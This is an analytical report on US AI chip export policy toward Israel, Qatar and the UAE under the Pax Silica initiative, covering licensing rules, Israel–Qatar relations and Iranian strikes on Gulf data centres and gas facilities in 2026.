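Nvidia is the only chip supplier that the region's largest projects have named. The power figures for Israel and Qatar are estimates for Blackwell GPUs, and those for Abu Dhabi are announced capacities:

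| Project | Power | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, more than 200,000 GPUs | 400–467 megawatts | Nvidia |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 megawatts | Nvidia |
| Qatar, up to 300,000 chips | 600–700 megawatts | Not stated |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4,000 megawatts | Not stated |

Nvidia therefore accounts for roughly 70 percent of the first three projects, or all of them if Qatar also buys from Nvidia. If the rest of the Abu Dhabi campus is included, the share with a named supplier falls to about a quarter, but much of that campus may not open for years. Nvidia will probably supply well over 70 percent of the chips due by 2028.

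Other suppliers include AMD, whose GPUs compete directly with Nvidia's. Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres and could install them in the Gulf, where both already operate. Amazon's chips come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company it bought in 2015. Cerebras, a Californian company, makes a single processor out of almost an entire silicon wafer. G42 has invested in Cerebras and was for a time its largest customer.

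Changing supplier takes work because developers have spent almost twenty years writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and code tuned for it can run slowly or not at all on other chips. Large companies such as OpenAI can afford to rewrite their code, but a hospital group or a start-up renting a few dozen GPUs usually can't. A data centre built around Nvidia's racks may also need different networking and cooling equipment.

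These rivals would give the region some protection against trouble at Nvidia, but very little against a change of policy in Washington, because all of them are American and subject to the same export controls. If the region bought from Huawei instead, it could lose access to American chips.

Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, reported on 26 November that the turmoil at Nvidia and uncertainty over American policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge. That is plausible for companies that run data centres, if customers start to see the United States as a less predictable place for their computers. But those companies would still need American chips.

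## Does signing bring chips, and on what terms?

Qatar's chip announcement came eight days after the signing and Israel's came fifteen days after, but the Israeli contracts predated the signing. Qatar's talks probably did too, although it is unclear when they began. The U.S. Department of Commerce compared the security terms of Qatar's deal to "prior deals with other countries in the region", presumably meaning the approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia in November 2025, three weeks before Pax Silica began.

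Judging by the dates, these countries probably did not simply trade their signatures for chips. Comparing how signatories and other countries fared would be a better test.

### Signatories and non-signatories

Most of the signatories had little chip access to gain by signing. Companies in seven of the nine countries that signed with the United States could usually import advanced chips without individual licences. Only Qatar and the UAE were subject to the general licence requirement, and the UAE's main buyers had been exempt since July.

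One of those seven, Singapore, lost that freedom within four days. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule describes these as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, the day Singapore signed the declaration. Singapore was also a founding member of Pax Silica, yet the rule treats it the same as Malaysia, which had not signed.

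Saudi Arabia, by contrast, was not among the ten signatories and does not seem to have joined Pax Silica, although Helberg said in January that talks were in their early stages. It still received approval for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips in November 2025, the same number as the UAE. Its state AI company, Humain, has since made further plans with Nvidia. Hancock reports that the plans involve about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, starting in late 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027.

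| Country | Pax Silica | One of the ten signatories? | American decisions on its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Joined January 2026 | Yes | Up to 300,000 approved, November 2026 |
| UAE | Joined January 2026 | Yes | Up to 35,000 approved for G42, November 2025; main buyers exempt from licences, July 2026 |
| Israel | Founding member | Yes | No change; usually needs no individual licence |
| Singapore | Founding member | Yes | New licence requirement, November 2026 |
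| Saudi Arabia | Apparently not a member | No | Up to 35,000 approved for Humain, November 2025 |
| Germany, Netherlands | Joined June 2026 | No | No change; usually need no individual licence |
| Malaysia | Apparently not a member | No | New licence requirement, November 2026 |

Two-thirds of Qatar's much larger approval is for data centres that American companies will operate, so it may not be a reward for signing. Saudi Arabia has similar plans. In November 2025 Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, which could hold 215,000 to 250,000 Blackwell GPUs at 2 to 2.33 kilowatts each. If Washington licenses a project that size while Saudi Arabia remains outside Pax Silica, it will be hard to argue that membership matters much for getting chips.

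American use of the chips seems to be a better guide to who gets them. The share for American use was two-thirds in Qatar's case, and the draft agreement with the UAE reserved four-fifths of the chips for American companies. Fifty of Humain's 84 megawatts are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). All three Gulf states had also promised large investments in the United States.

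Singapore's case suggests another reason a signature is worth so little. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. A country can be on excellent terms with Helberg's office and still lose access because of officials elsewhere in Washington.

### From quotas to separate deals

The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 set national limits from which a government could estimate how many chips its companies could import. The rule also created a worldwide licence requirement and took effect on 13 January, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

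That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No general replacement followed, and the old text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from an American law firm, says this left companies unsure which parts still applied. The rule of 19 November 2026 removed most of the old text.

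The United States dealt with the Gulf states one at a time, from the partnerships of May 2025 to Qatar's allowance in November 2026, and each arrangement has its own terms and dates.

A favoured country can get far more chips this way. Qatar's 300,000 chips are six times the old basic limit of about 50,000 H100 equivalents, even if each counts as only one H100. But a country without a deal has no default allowance, and officials can change the terms of any deal. This gives governments a reason to sign almost anything harmless that Washington proposes, even if nobody has promised them chips in return.

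Export Compliance Daily (2024) described an earlier plan to approve trustworthy data centres, which could then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe and secure. The UAE's exemption for G42 is similar in that it depends on trust in a named buyer.

### One licence from application to inspection

Suppose Qai, Qatar's state AI company, orders 10,000 Nvidia GPUs for a data centre near Doha. The exporter, which could be Nvidia or the company that assembles the servers, applies for approval from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The application lists the basic details of the order, the companies that will handle the shipment and the building where the chips will go. The exporter still has to apply under the national allowance, but the department has agreed in advance to approve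 such exports if they meet the terms.

The bureau then consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which normally have 30 days to give their views. If they disagree, the case moves up through committees of more senior officials. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, but time spent waiting for information doesn't count, and some applications take much longer.

Reviewers will want to know who owns the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms in its guidance that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if it is located elsewhere. A Chinese cloud company therefore can't avoid the controls by opening a subsidiary in Doha. Qai belongs to Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, so its ownership should be easy to settle unless Qai brings a Chinese investor into the project.

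If the officials approve the sale, they can attach conditions. The security terms of Qatar's deal probably require the chips to stay in an approved building, the operator to control who can enter it, and Qai to check who is renting the machines and who owns those customers. The exact wording is hard to know because US law generally keeps the details of individual licences confidential.

A Federal Register rule on certain chips bound for China gives some idea of how detailed export conditions can be. It limits shipments of each product to 50 percent of the quantity sold for use in the United States and requires the recipient to screen customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. These terms don't apply to Qatar, whose chips are probably newer and whose government Washington trusts more, but Washington has the same concern about remote users there.

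Nvidia can ship once it has the licence, but delivery may come long after approval. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports on licences that the bureau granted for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, which the records list as "Approved, not shipped". Washington approved nearly three times as many chips for China, the main target of Pax Silica, as it later did for Qatar, though those for China were probably less advanced.

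After delivery, American officials can visit the data centre and compare the serial numbers on the racks with the shipping records. They may also ask for customer records, since the wrong people could be using the GPUs even if none are missing. The bureau's most useful threat is probably to hold up the next shipment. Qatar's allowance runs through 2028, so Qai will have a strong reason to comply until then, but less reason once it has all its chips.

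### When a Chinese company rents the chips

For years, Chinese companies that could not import GPUs under US export controls could legally rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export under its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

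The rule of 19 November closes much of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in China. (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as covering data centres located in embargoed countries, but both law firms read it as worldwide.)

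The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. To get a chip's TPP, you multiply its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. A Blackwell GPU in one of Nvidia's large racks does about 5,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

5,000 × 8 = 40,000 TPP per GPU

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 GPUs

A data centre crosses the threshold when it provides Chinese companies with just over four racks of 72 GPUs each. That is 0.1 percent of Qatar's allowance, too little to train a leading AI model in a reasonable time but enough for a lot of smaller work.

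An operator can't get round the limit by spreading the work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources over a network and work as one system. If a Chinese-owned games company rents 200 Blackwell GPUs in Doha and 150 at a linked site in Dubai, the total of 14 million TPP is over the limit.

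The rule also covers later changes of use. A data centre might import chips to serve a Qatari bank, lose the bank as a customer and rent the chips to a Chinese company. That change could require a licence, even if the company that now holds the chips had no part in the original purchase.

A Gulf operator therefore has to establish where each large customer is headquartered, who ultimately owns it, how much computing power it uses, and whether it is reselling any of that power. Johnson quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. More than 20 countries, including Libya and Sudan, are under US arms embargoes, so an operator with customers across the region can't screen only for Chinese companies. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator that deliberately avoids asking has a poor defence.

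G42's exemption from individual licences probably doesn't help it with the November rule, because the exemption concerns chips going to approved buyers in the UAE, while the rule depends on who finally uses them. But the system G42 is piloting to track its workloads should make the checks easier.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", which could be serious even for an operator that has all the chips it currently wants, because it will need replacements and newer models. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements open to dispute. Companies have until 19 January to comment on the rule.

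An exception covers recommendation systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. It could matter to Chinese online shops and social media companies that serve customers in the Gulf, but it wouldn't let them train a large chatbot on the same machines.

Governments could face penalties too. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it could respond by imposing import restrictions or new licence requirements, or by putting companies on a trade blacklist. This gives Qatar and the UAE a much stronger reason to police their data centres than anything in the San Francisco Declaration does.

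### What Congress may add

In early December 2026 Congress was considering adding three bills on chip controls to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, had already reported in July on a move to attach the measures, well before the Nvidia scandal.

The bills' chances improved on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled his support for the first time. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed to attach them to the defense bill. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and Trump had to sign it.

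The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It should have little direct effect on Israel, Qatar and the UAE, since none of them is a likely target. The MATCH Act mainly concerns chipmaking equipment, and would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt controls similar to US ones.

The Chip Security Act would affect all three countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of becoming law, the bill would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose between several methods, such as signals that verify a chip's location or periodic audits at the data centre. The requirement would apply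 to exports to any foreign country, including chips for Israel that need no individual licence today.

Rehman thinks the audits could be too easy to cheat. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move hardware before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make visits at short notice. This is a fair criticism of an audit that only counts hardware, but it applies less to location signals. Those signals can show that a GPU is still in Abu Dhabi, but not who is using it.

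Outside Congress, opinion is divided. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't credibly claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can use. The former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for passing the defence bill without the chip measures, which he thinks would harm the American chip industry.

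### The argument over Gulf exports

According to Morningstar, Washington blocked most large GPU exports to the Gulf until 2025 because it feared the chips would end up in China. The Trump administration now presents the same exports as a way to extend American influence. The Commerce Department claimed that Qatar's deal "secures America’s status as the world’s leading SI power".

The reasoning is that the Gulf states will build data centres whatever Washington does. Selling them chips ties their engineers and customers to American technology and lets Washington set security conditions, while refusing may eventually push them towards Huawei. Washington also has commercial reasons. When it relaxed the rules for the UAE in July, it valued the country's investments in the United States at more than $1 trillion, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026).

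I find the point about influence fairly convincing, but the threat of a switch to Huawei is weaker than it sounds. Huawei could hardly supply several large Gulf projects any time soon, so Washington could probably demand stricter terms without losing its customers. The threat will become more serious if Chinese production catches up.

Critics worry first about diversion. A complete Blackwell rack would be hard to smuggle because it weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling. Remote use is the more plausible danger in the Gulf, and the safeguards against it rely heavily on operators identifying their customers correctly.

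The other worry is that the United States is letting too much of the world's most powerful computing capacity move abroad. It applies even if no chips reach Chinese users, because the host government controls the land and electricity supply and could use that control in a dispute with Washington. Stargate UAE and Qatar's full allowance would together need 1.6 to 1.7 gigawatts, about a sixth of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI and its partners originally planned for Stargate in the United States. The complete Abu Dhabi campus would bring the Gulf total to more than half of those 10 gigawatts.

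Having American companies operate the data centres reduces the risk of diversion, but the computers are still in the region. It may also bring more valuable software there, because a company that trains or runs a leading model abroad has to keep a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) in that country. The January 2025 rule controlled exports of some advanced models' weights. The November 2026 rule removed those controls, so current policy focuses on the chips and the people who use them.

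Trump seems to have mixed feelings about American companies building abroad. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) reported on 23 November that his warning to such companies had added to the risks facing $153 billion of planned projects in the region. The Commerce Department announced Qatar's deal the same day. If Trump carries out the threat, American companies may not order all the chips that his administration has agreed to license for their data centres there.

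## How can Israel and Qatar belong to the same pact?

Israel and Qatar have no diplomatic relations, and in September 2025 Israel bombed Qatar's capital. Both can belong to Pax Silica because it gives them very few obligations to each other. Each government makes promises about its own policies and arranges its chips and investments with Washington. There is no public record of an Israeli–Qatari project under the initiative, or of a meeting between the two countries' officials at one of its events.

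Al-Monitor wrote that Israel, the UAE and Qatar were "deepening regional cooperation with Washington" by signing the declaration. That is fair, but it doesn't mean the three are cooperating with one another. So far only Israel and the UAE seem to be doing much of that.

### From a trade mission to an air strike

Guzansky and Zalayet (2025), writing for the Israeli think tank INSS, call Qatar the pioneer among the Gulf states in relations with Israel, which had a permanent mission there in 1996. Qatar closed the mission in 2009, during an earlier war in Gaza. When the UAE established relations with Israel in 2020 under the US-brokered Abraham Accords, Qatar called the accords a betrayal of the Palestinian cause. Its foreign minister has said Qatar would join them only if Israel were serious about a two-state solution.

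Even so, Qatar has dealt with Israel over Gaza for years. It has hosted Hamas's political leaders since 2012, and for several years it sent money to Gaza with the Israeli government's consent. During the war that began in October 2023, it helped arrange temporary ceasefires and the release of hostages.

On 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft attacked Hamas leaders in a residential part of Doha. The strike killed six people but apparently not the leaders, according to My Pluralist's *Abraham Accords to Israeli Strikes in Qatar* (2025). One of the dead was a Qatari security guard, and Qatar responded by scaling back its mediation. Israel is America's closest partner in the Middle East, and Qatar hosts American forces. Two days after the attack, *The Widespread Fallout of Israel's Qatar Strikes* (Hamzawy, Leber and colleagues, 2025) appeared under a line saying that it had "eliminated the notion"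 that the region could rely on American protection.

After Israel's strike on Qatar, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called his Qatari counterpart, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, at Washington's urging and expressed regret, which some reports describe as an apology. Trump's executive order on Qatar's security, which came at about the same time, would in principle apply to an Israeli attack too. Qatar thus got its assurance against another strike directly from Washington, three months before Pax Silica existed. The reported text of the San Francisco Declaration contains no commitment by Israel not to attack Qatar again.

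### Contacts around the signing

Relations were still poor in the months before the signing. In August 2026 Israel reportedly stopped selling weapons to Qatar. Israel's Channel 12 reported the decision but did not explain its timing (Shapiro, 2026, *Israel to stop selling military equipment to Qatar*). Israel did not sell to Qatar directly, so the weapons presumably went through intermediaries.

The two governments still talk about Gaza. In September Michael Eisenberg, who handles Gaza for Netanyahu, spent about half an hour in New York with the Qatari emir's envoy, Ali Al-Thawadi. They discussed Trump's plan for the territory and the humanitarian steps Israel had promised, according to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu’s Gaza envoy met Qatari official before UN speech criticizing Doha* (2026). About a day later Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Qatar had spent billions of dollars spreading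 lies about Israel.

Jewish Insider listed Eisenberg, who is also a venture capitalist, among the guests at the Pax Silica summit in June. The Peninsula's *Qatar participates in Pax Silica Summit* (2026) reported that Qatar's trade minister, Ahmed bin Mohammed Al Sayed, also attended. They may have spoken privately, but there is no record of it.

Israel's election that autumn added to the strain between the two countries. In late October Qatar denied financing efforts to influence the result, and complained that Israeli politicians were drawing it into their domestic disputes (Yakın Doğu Haber's *İsrail rejimiyle açık ticari ilişkileri başlatan ilk Körfez rejimi Kat…* (2026)). Two days after the signing, Al-Monitor's *Israel, UAE, Qatar sign US AI pact as Nvidia reels* (2026) advertised a profile of the "kingmaker" in the new Israeli parliament. This suggests that the parties had not yet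 agreed on a coalition. If so, the outgoing government signed the declaration, and its successor will have to decide what to do with it.

Qatar did not soften its language about Israel after both countries signed the declaration. Five days later, in Vienna, it called for swift international action to deter "Israeli aggression" (The Peninsula, *Qatar: Continued Israeli aggression poses grave threat*, 2026). On 25 November, *Qatar says Israeli attacks undermine peace efforts across region* (Alsaidi, 2026) reported further Qatari criticism of Israeli attacks on Syria, Lebanon, Gaza and the West Bank. Between those dates, Sheikh Mohammed chaired Qatar's annual strategic dialogue with the US secretary of state (Gulf Times, *Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs, US Secretary of State Chair*, 2026). Qatar evidently sees no contradiction between condemning Israel and moving closer to Israel's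 main ally.

### One text, separate deals

A government can sign a multilateral document without recognising the other signatories. Israel and Qatar both belong to the United Nations and the World Trade Organization, and Pax Silica requires less contact than either. Its members make no formal defence commitments, according to The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026). Because the San Francisco Declaration leaves enforcement to each government, Qatar could comply fully without exchanging any documents with Israel.

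Helberg's tour of the region in January 2026 shows how the arrangement works. He signed the Pax Silica Declaration with Al Sayed in Doha on the 12th. On the 15th he chaired an economic dialogue in Abu Dhabi with Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister of state (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the Eleventh U.S.-UAE Economic Policy Dialogue* (2026)). A day later he launched a joint statement with Israel at the City of David, an archaeological site in East Jerusalem.

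Qatar regards East Jerusalem as occupied Palestinian territory, so its minister could hardly have attended that last ceremony, but he didn't need to. Helberg (2026), in *Signing of the U.S.-Israel Joint Statement (Pax Silica Framework)*, praised Netanyahu by name and spoke of taking the US–Israeli alliance "from the battlefield to the laboratories". Helberg could say this in Jerusalem four days after signing with Qatar because the two governments were dealing with him separately.

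The practical projects are mostly separate too. A Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder described "Fort Foundry One", a planned industrial park in Israel, as a US–Israeli venture. Israel has no say in the Commerce Department agreement that Qatar's 300,000 chips depend on, or in the American export rule that the UAE's main buyers rely on.

The November ceremony brought the countries somewhat closer, since a State Department photo in Combs's article shows that officials from all ten governments signed. But appearing in a group of ten is much easier to defend at home than holding a bilateral meeting. Al Sayed had described the January declaration as "a new milestone in the Qatar–US partnership", and Qatar can describe the November one the same way.

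The UAE set a precedent for this kind of arrangement in 2015, five years before it recognised Israel, by letting Israel open an office in Abu Dhabi. The office was accredited to the International Renewable Energy Agency, which has its headquarters there, and the UAE insisted that its policy towards Israel had not changed. The agency gave both governments a respectable reason to have Israeli diplomats in the city.

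### What the three do together

At the June summit, the UAE held bilateral talks with both Qatar and Israel, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The trilateral economic dialogue that Helberg announced there included Israel and the UAE, but not Qatar. The public record of cooperation is uneven:

| Countries | Diplomatic relations | Talks at Pax Silica events | Joint work on AI |
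|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and the UAE | Since 2020 | Yes, June 2026 | Some, mostly begun before Pax Silica |
| Qatar and the UAE | Yes, after a break from 2017 to 2021 | Yes, June 2026 | No joint Pax Silica project on record |
| Israel and Qatar | None | None on record | None on record |
| All three | – | Only as part of larger groups | None on record |

Israel and the UAE began working together on AI almost as soon as they established diplomatic relations. In 2020 Abu Dhabi's AI university and Israel's Weizmann Institute agreed on joint research, and the following year G42 and the Israeli arms maker Rafael announced a joint venture in AI and data analysis. In a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Vakil and Quilliam (2023) found that the relationship had developed quickly, particularly through economic exchanges. A trade agreement has been in force since 2023 (JNS, *US economic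 envoy begins trip to Israel, Gulf states*).

This business survived the war in Gaza. Trade between the two countries rose 11 percent in 2024, to $3.24 billion, according to MERIP's *The Military Industrial Backbone of Normalization* (2025), which is highly critical of both governments. The report also describes an exhibition with joint displays of unmanned systems and cyber tools. But a year's trade is small by the standards of AI, at about a ninth of the estimated cost of Stargate UAE. In early 2026 Helberg himself called the two countries' collaboration on technology "nascent".

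The Moshe Dayan Center at Tel Aviv University reports that before October 2023, Israeli regulators and public opposition blocked several major Emirati investments in Israel. An Emirati fund trying to buy into a sensitive Israeli technology company might have the same trouble today, even though both governments have signed a declaration about trusted partners.

A pipeline has carried Qatari gas to the UAE since 2007, and the gas kept flowing even when the UAE cut relations with Qatar in 2017 and joined a blockade of the country. Israel has no comparable connection to either of them. In January Helberg mentioned discussions about the India–Middle East–Europe Corridor, a planned trade route that would run through the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Israel. It could eventually carry data and electricity as well as goods, but the route announced in 2023 bypasses Qatar.

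Israel and Qatar may end up with a technological link that neither government arranged. If Qatar fills its data centres with Nvidia racks, much of the networking equipment will be designed by Nvidia's engineers in Israel. Qatar would then depend on Israeli work to run its computers but order the equipment from an American company.

Israeli and Qatari officials would most likely have their first regular contact in the proposed working groups. They could sit on the same group without much difficulty, as they do in other international bodies, but sharing useful information would be harder. Israel has offered to help protect members' computing and energy infrastructure, which might mean Israeli experts studying the weak points of a data centre or power station. Qatar seems very unlikely to agree to that so soon after the strike on Doha.

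### Could shared supply chains ease relations?

Helberg told a House committee in February 2026 that Pax Silica offered "a new road toward normalization" between Israel and Qatar, Jewish Insider's *Jacob Helberg: Economic diplomacy could lead to Qatar-Israel normalization* (2026) reported. In Jewish Insider's *Jacob Helberg is betting AI will be a bridge across a fractured* (2026), he reasoned that people who do business together find things they agree on, and said he had noticed how comfortably business people in the region kept politics out of their work. He also said that the administration's goal was to expand the Abraham Accords.

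An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post makes a similar case from the Israeli side. According to the article, technology partnerships should create stronger ties than an ordinary sale because they need sustained cooperation and the transfer of knowledge, and Pax Silica is likely to deepen the partnerships that the accords made possible.

The Israeli–Emirati experience supports only part of this. It shows that two countries with diplomatic relations can keep trading through a war that strains those relations. But the trade agreement and most of the business came after recognition, so the experience is weak evidence that business can lead to recognition. The renewable energy office is a better example for Helberg, although the UAE had much stronger reasons to recognise Israel in 2020, including a shared fear of Iran and the prospect of American weapons.

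Military cooperation is a more worrying comparison. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on documents obtained by The Washington Post, described an American "Regional Security Construct" that included Israel, Qatar and the UAE. In April 2025 all three joined an air exercise in Greece, the first time Qatar had trained with Israel. Israel bombed Doha five months later. If planning and training together under American leadership did not prevent the bombing, a declaration on supply chains is unlikely to restrain its signatories much.

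Helberg's theory also requires people to do business together, and Pax Silica gives Israelis and Qataris little reason to. Qatar mainly needs chips, which Israel can't supply. Israel doesn't need Qatari gas and has other possible sources of capital. Washington made it easy for both to join by dealing with each separately, but that also removes most of the pressure on them to deal with each other.

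More direct American pressure on Qatar to normalize relations with Israel has not worked so far. In May 2026 Trump sought to tie a peace deal with Iran to more countries, including Qatar, joining the Abraham Accords, according to Octagon AI's *Will Israel and Qatar normalize relations before 2027?*. Qatar still had not joined the accords when it signed the San Francisco Declaration.

### Critics at home

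The Israeli objection is that Qatar gains respectability from the pact while still working against Israel. Ariel Admoni, a researcher on Qatar, argues in JISS's *What Is Prohibited to Israel Is Permitted to Qatar* that Qatari money is attractive to American AI projects and buys Qatar a kind of "strategic immunity". He fears that the need to "preserve the alliance" will force Israel to hold back when Qatar acts against it. He sees the same pattern in the Global Counterterrorism Forum, where Qatar is a respected member despite hosting Hamas leaders.

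Israel has shown little sign of such restraint. Since Qatar joined Pax Silica, Israel has reportedly ended arms sales to it, and Netanyahu has denounced it at the UN. Admoni's argument would be stronger if Israel wanted to strike Doha again, because Washington now has data centres and investments to protect there as well as an air base. Many people outside Israel would see such restraint as a benefit.

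Criticism inside Qatar is harder to find, since the country has no political parties and its laws restrict the press. The New Arab, a London-based outlet with Qatari funding, came close to such criticism when Qatar joined in January, writing that the initiative bypassed unresolved political issues, "including Israel's genocide in Gaza". The article did not call on Qatar to withdraw, but the phrase suggests why Qatari officials talk about their partnership with Washington and say little about Israel.

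Emirati critics are similarly cautious. The Moshe Dayan Center spoke to a wide range of analysts and academics from the UAE and Bahrain for its study of relations with Israel. It withheld their names because their comments were critical and the subject was sensitive.

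## Can AI infrastructure in the region be protected in a war?

Iran did lasting damage to data centres and gas plants in the Gulf in 2026, despite the region's expensive air defences. Most of Amazon's cloud customers there recovered because they could restore their data elsewhere. The data centres and gas plants are taking far longer to replace, and the San Francisco Declaration doesn't oblige anyone to defend them.

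The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. An agreement in June to end the war broke down within weeks.

| Target | Attacked | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon data centres, UAE | 1 March | Data in one of three zones lost; no repair date (September) |
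| Amazon data centres, Bahrain | 1 March and later | Offline; no repair date (September) |
| Two gas liquefaction lines, Qatar | 18–19 March | Due back in mid to late 2029 (December) |
| One gas-to-liquids line, Qatar | 18–19 March | Due to restart within weeks (December) |
| Shipping through Hormuz | Since 28 February | Traffic about 65 percent below normal (November) |

### Amazon's data centres

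On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) reported that banking and payment services failed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the US military.

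Cloud companies normally guard against failures by dividing each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power supplies. A customer with copies in two zones can keep working if one zone burns down. Fires and power cuts rarely hit two zones on the same day, but an enemy can deliberately attack both. The drones knocked out two of AWS's three zones in the UAE at once, which CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* treats as evidence of the system's limits.

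Within days of the drone strikes on its data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain had a second disruption later in March, which w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) linked to drone activity. Cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site some months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

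On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the whole Bahrain region was offline too. Most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no completion date.

Copying an AI model abroad is easy. If its weights take up 2 terabytes, a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can move them in under three minutes:

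16,000 gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

The GPUs have to stay behind, though. A company that lost 10,000 of them in Doha would need to rent 10,000 somewhere else, at a time when compute is scarce. Governments also have a legal problem, since many want sensitive data at home to keep it out of other countries' jurisdiction. Estonia's solution is a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which holds copies of important state databases under an agreement that gives them protection similar to an embassy's.

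### Qatar's gas

Iranian missiles struck Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar liquefies its gas, on 18 and 19 March. They disabled two of its 14 LNG production lines. Together, the two had made 12.8 million tonnes a year, or about 17 percent of the country's exports. LNG Industry (2026) reported that the state company, QatarEnergy, expected to lose about $20 billion a year in revenue. That is about $1,560 per tonne, three times an ordinary LNG price, so the estimate is probably based on wartime prices and includes lost by-products.

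The undamaged LNG trains also stopped. In April the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that even if the restart began in May, they would not all be running before the end of August (The National, 2026). QatarEnergy was not ready to restart them until June, according to Zawya's *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month*.

Saad al-Kaabi, Qatar's energy minister, gave the latest repair dates on 5 December. The two damaged trains should return between mid and late 2029, near the short end of the original estimate of three to five years. One of the two lines at Pearl, a plant that turns gas into liquid fuels, should restart after about nine or ten months, sooner than the minimum of a year that AOG Digital had reported. Varghese (2026) also reports, in *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*, that the first train of a large expansion will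 open in the first half of 2027. New trains could therefore replace the lost capacity well before the damaged ones are repaired.

Qatar's AI plans don't depend much on those trains. Powering the 300,000 chips that Washington has approved would take gas equal to only about 1 percent of the country's pre-war LNG exports. A strike on the power station or substation supplying a data centre would be a much bigger problem.

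### From Ras Laffan to Asia's chip factories

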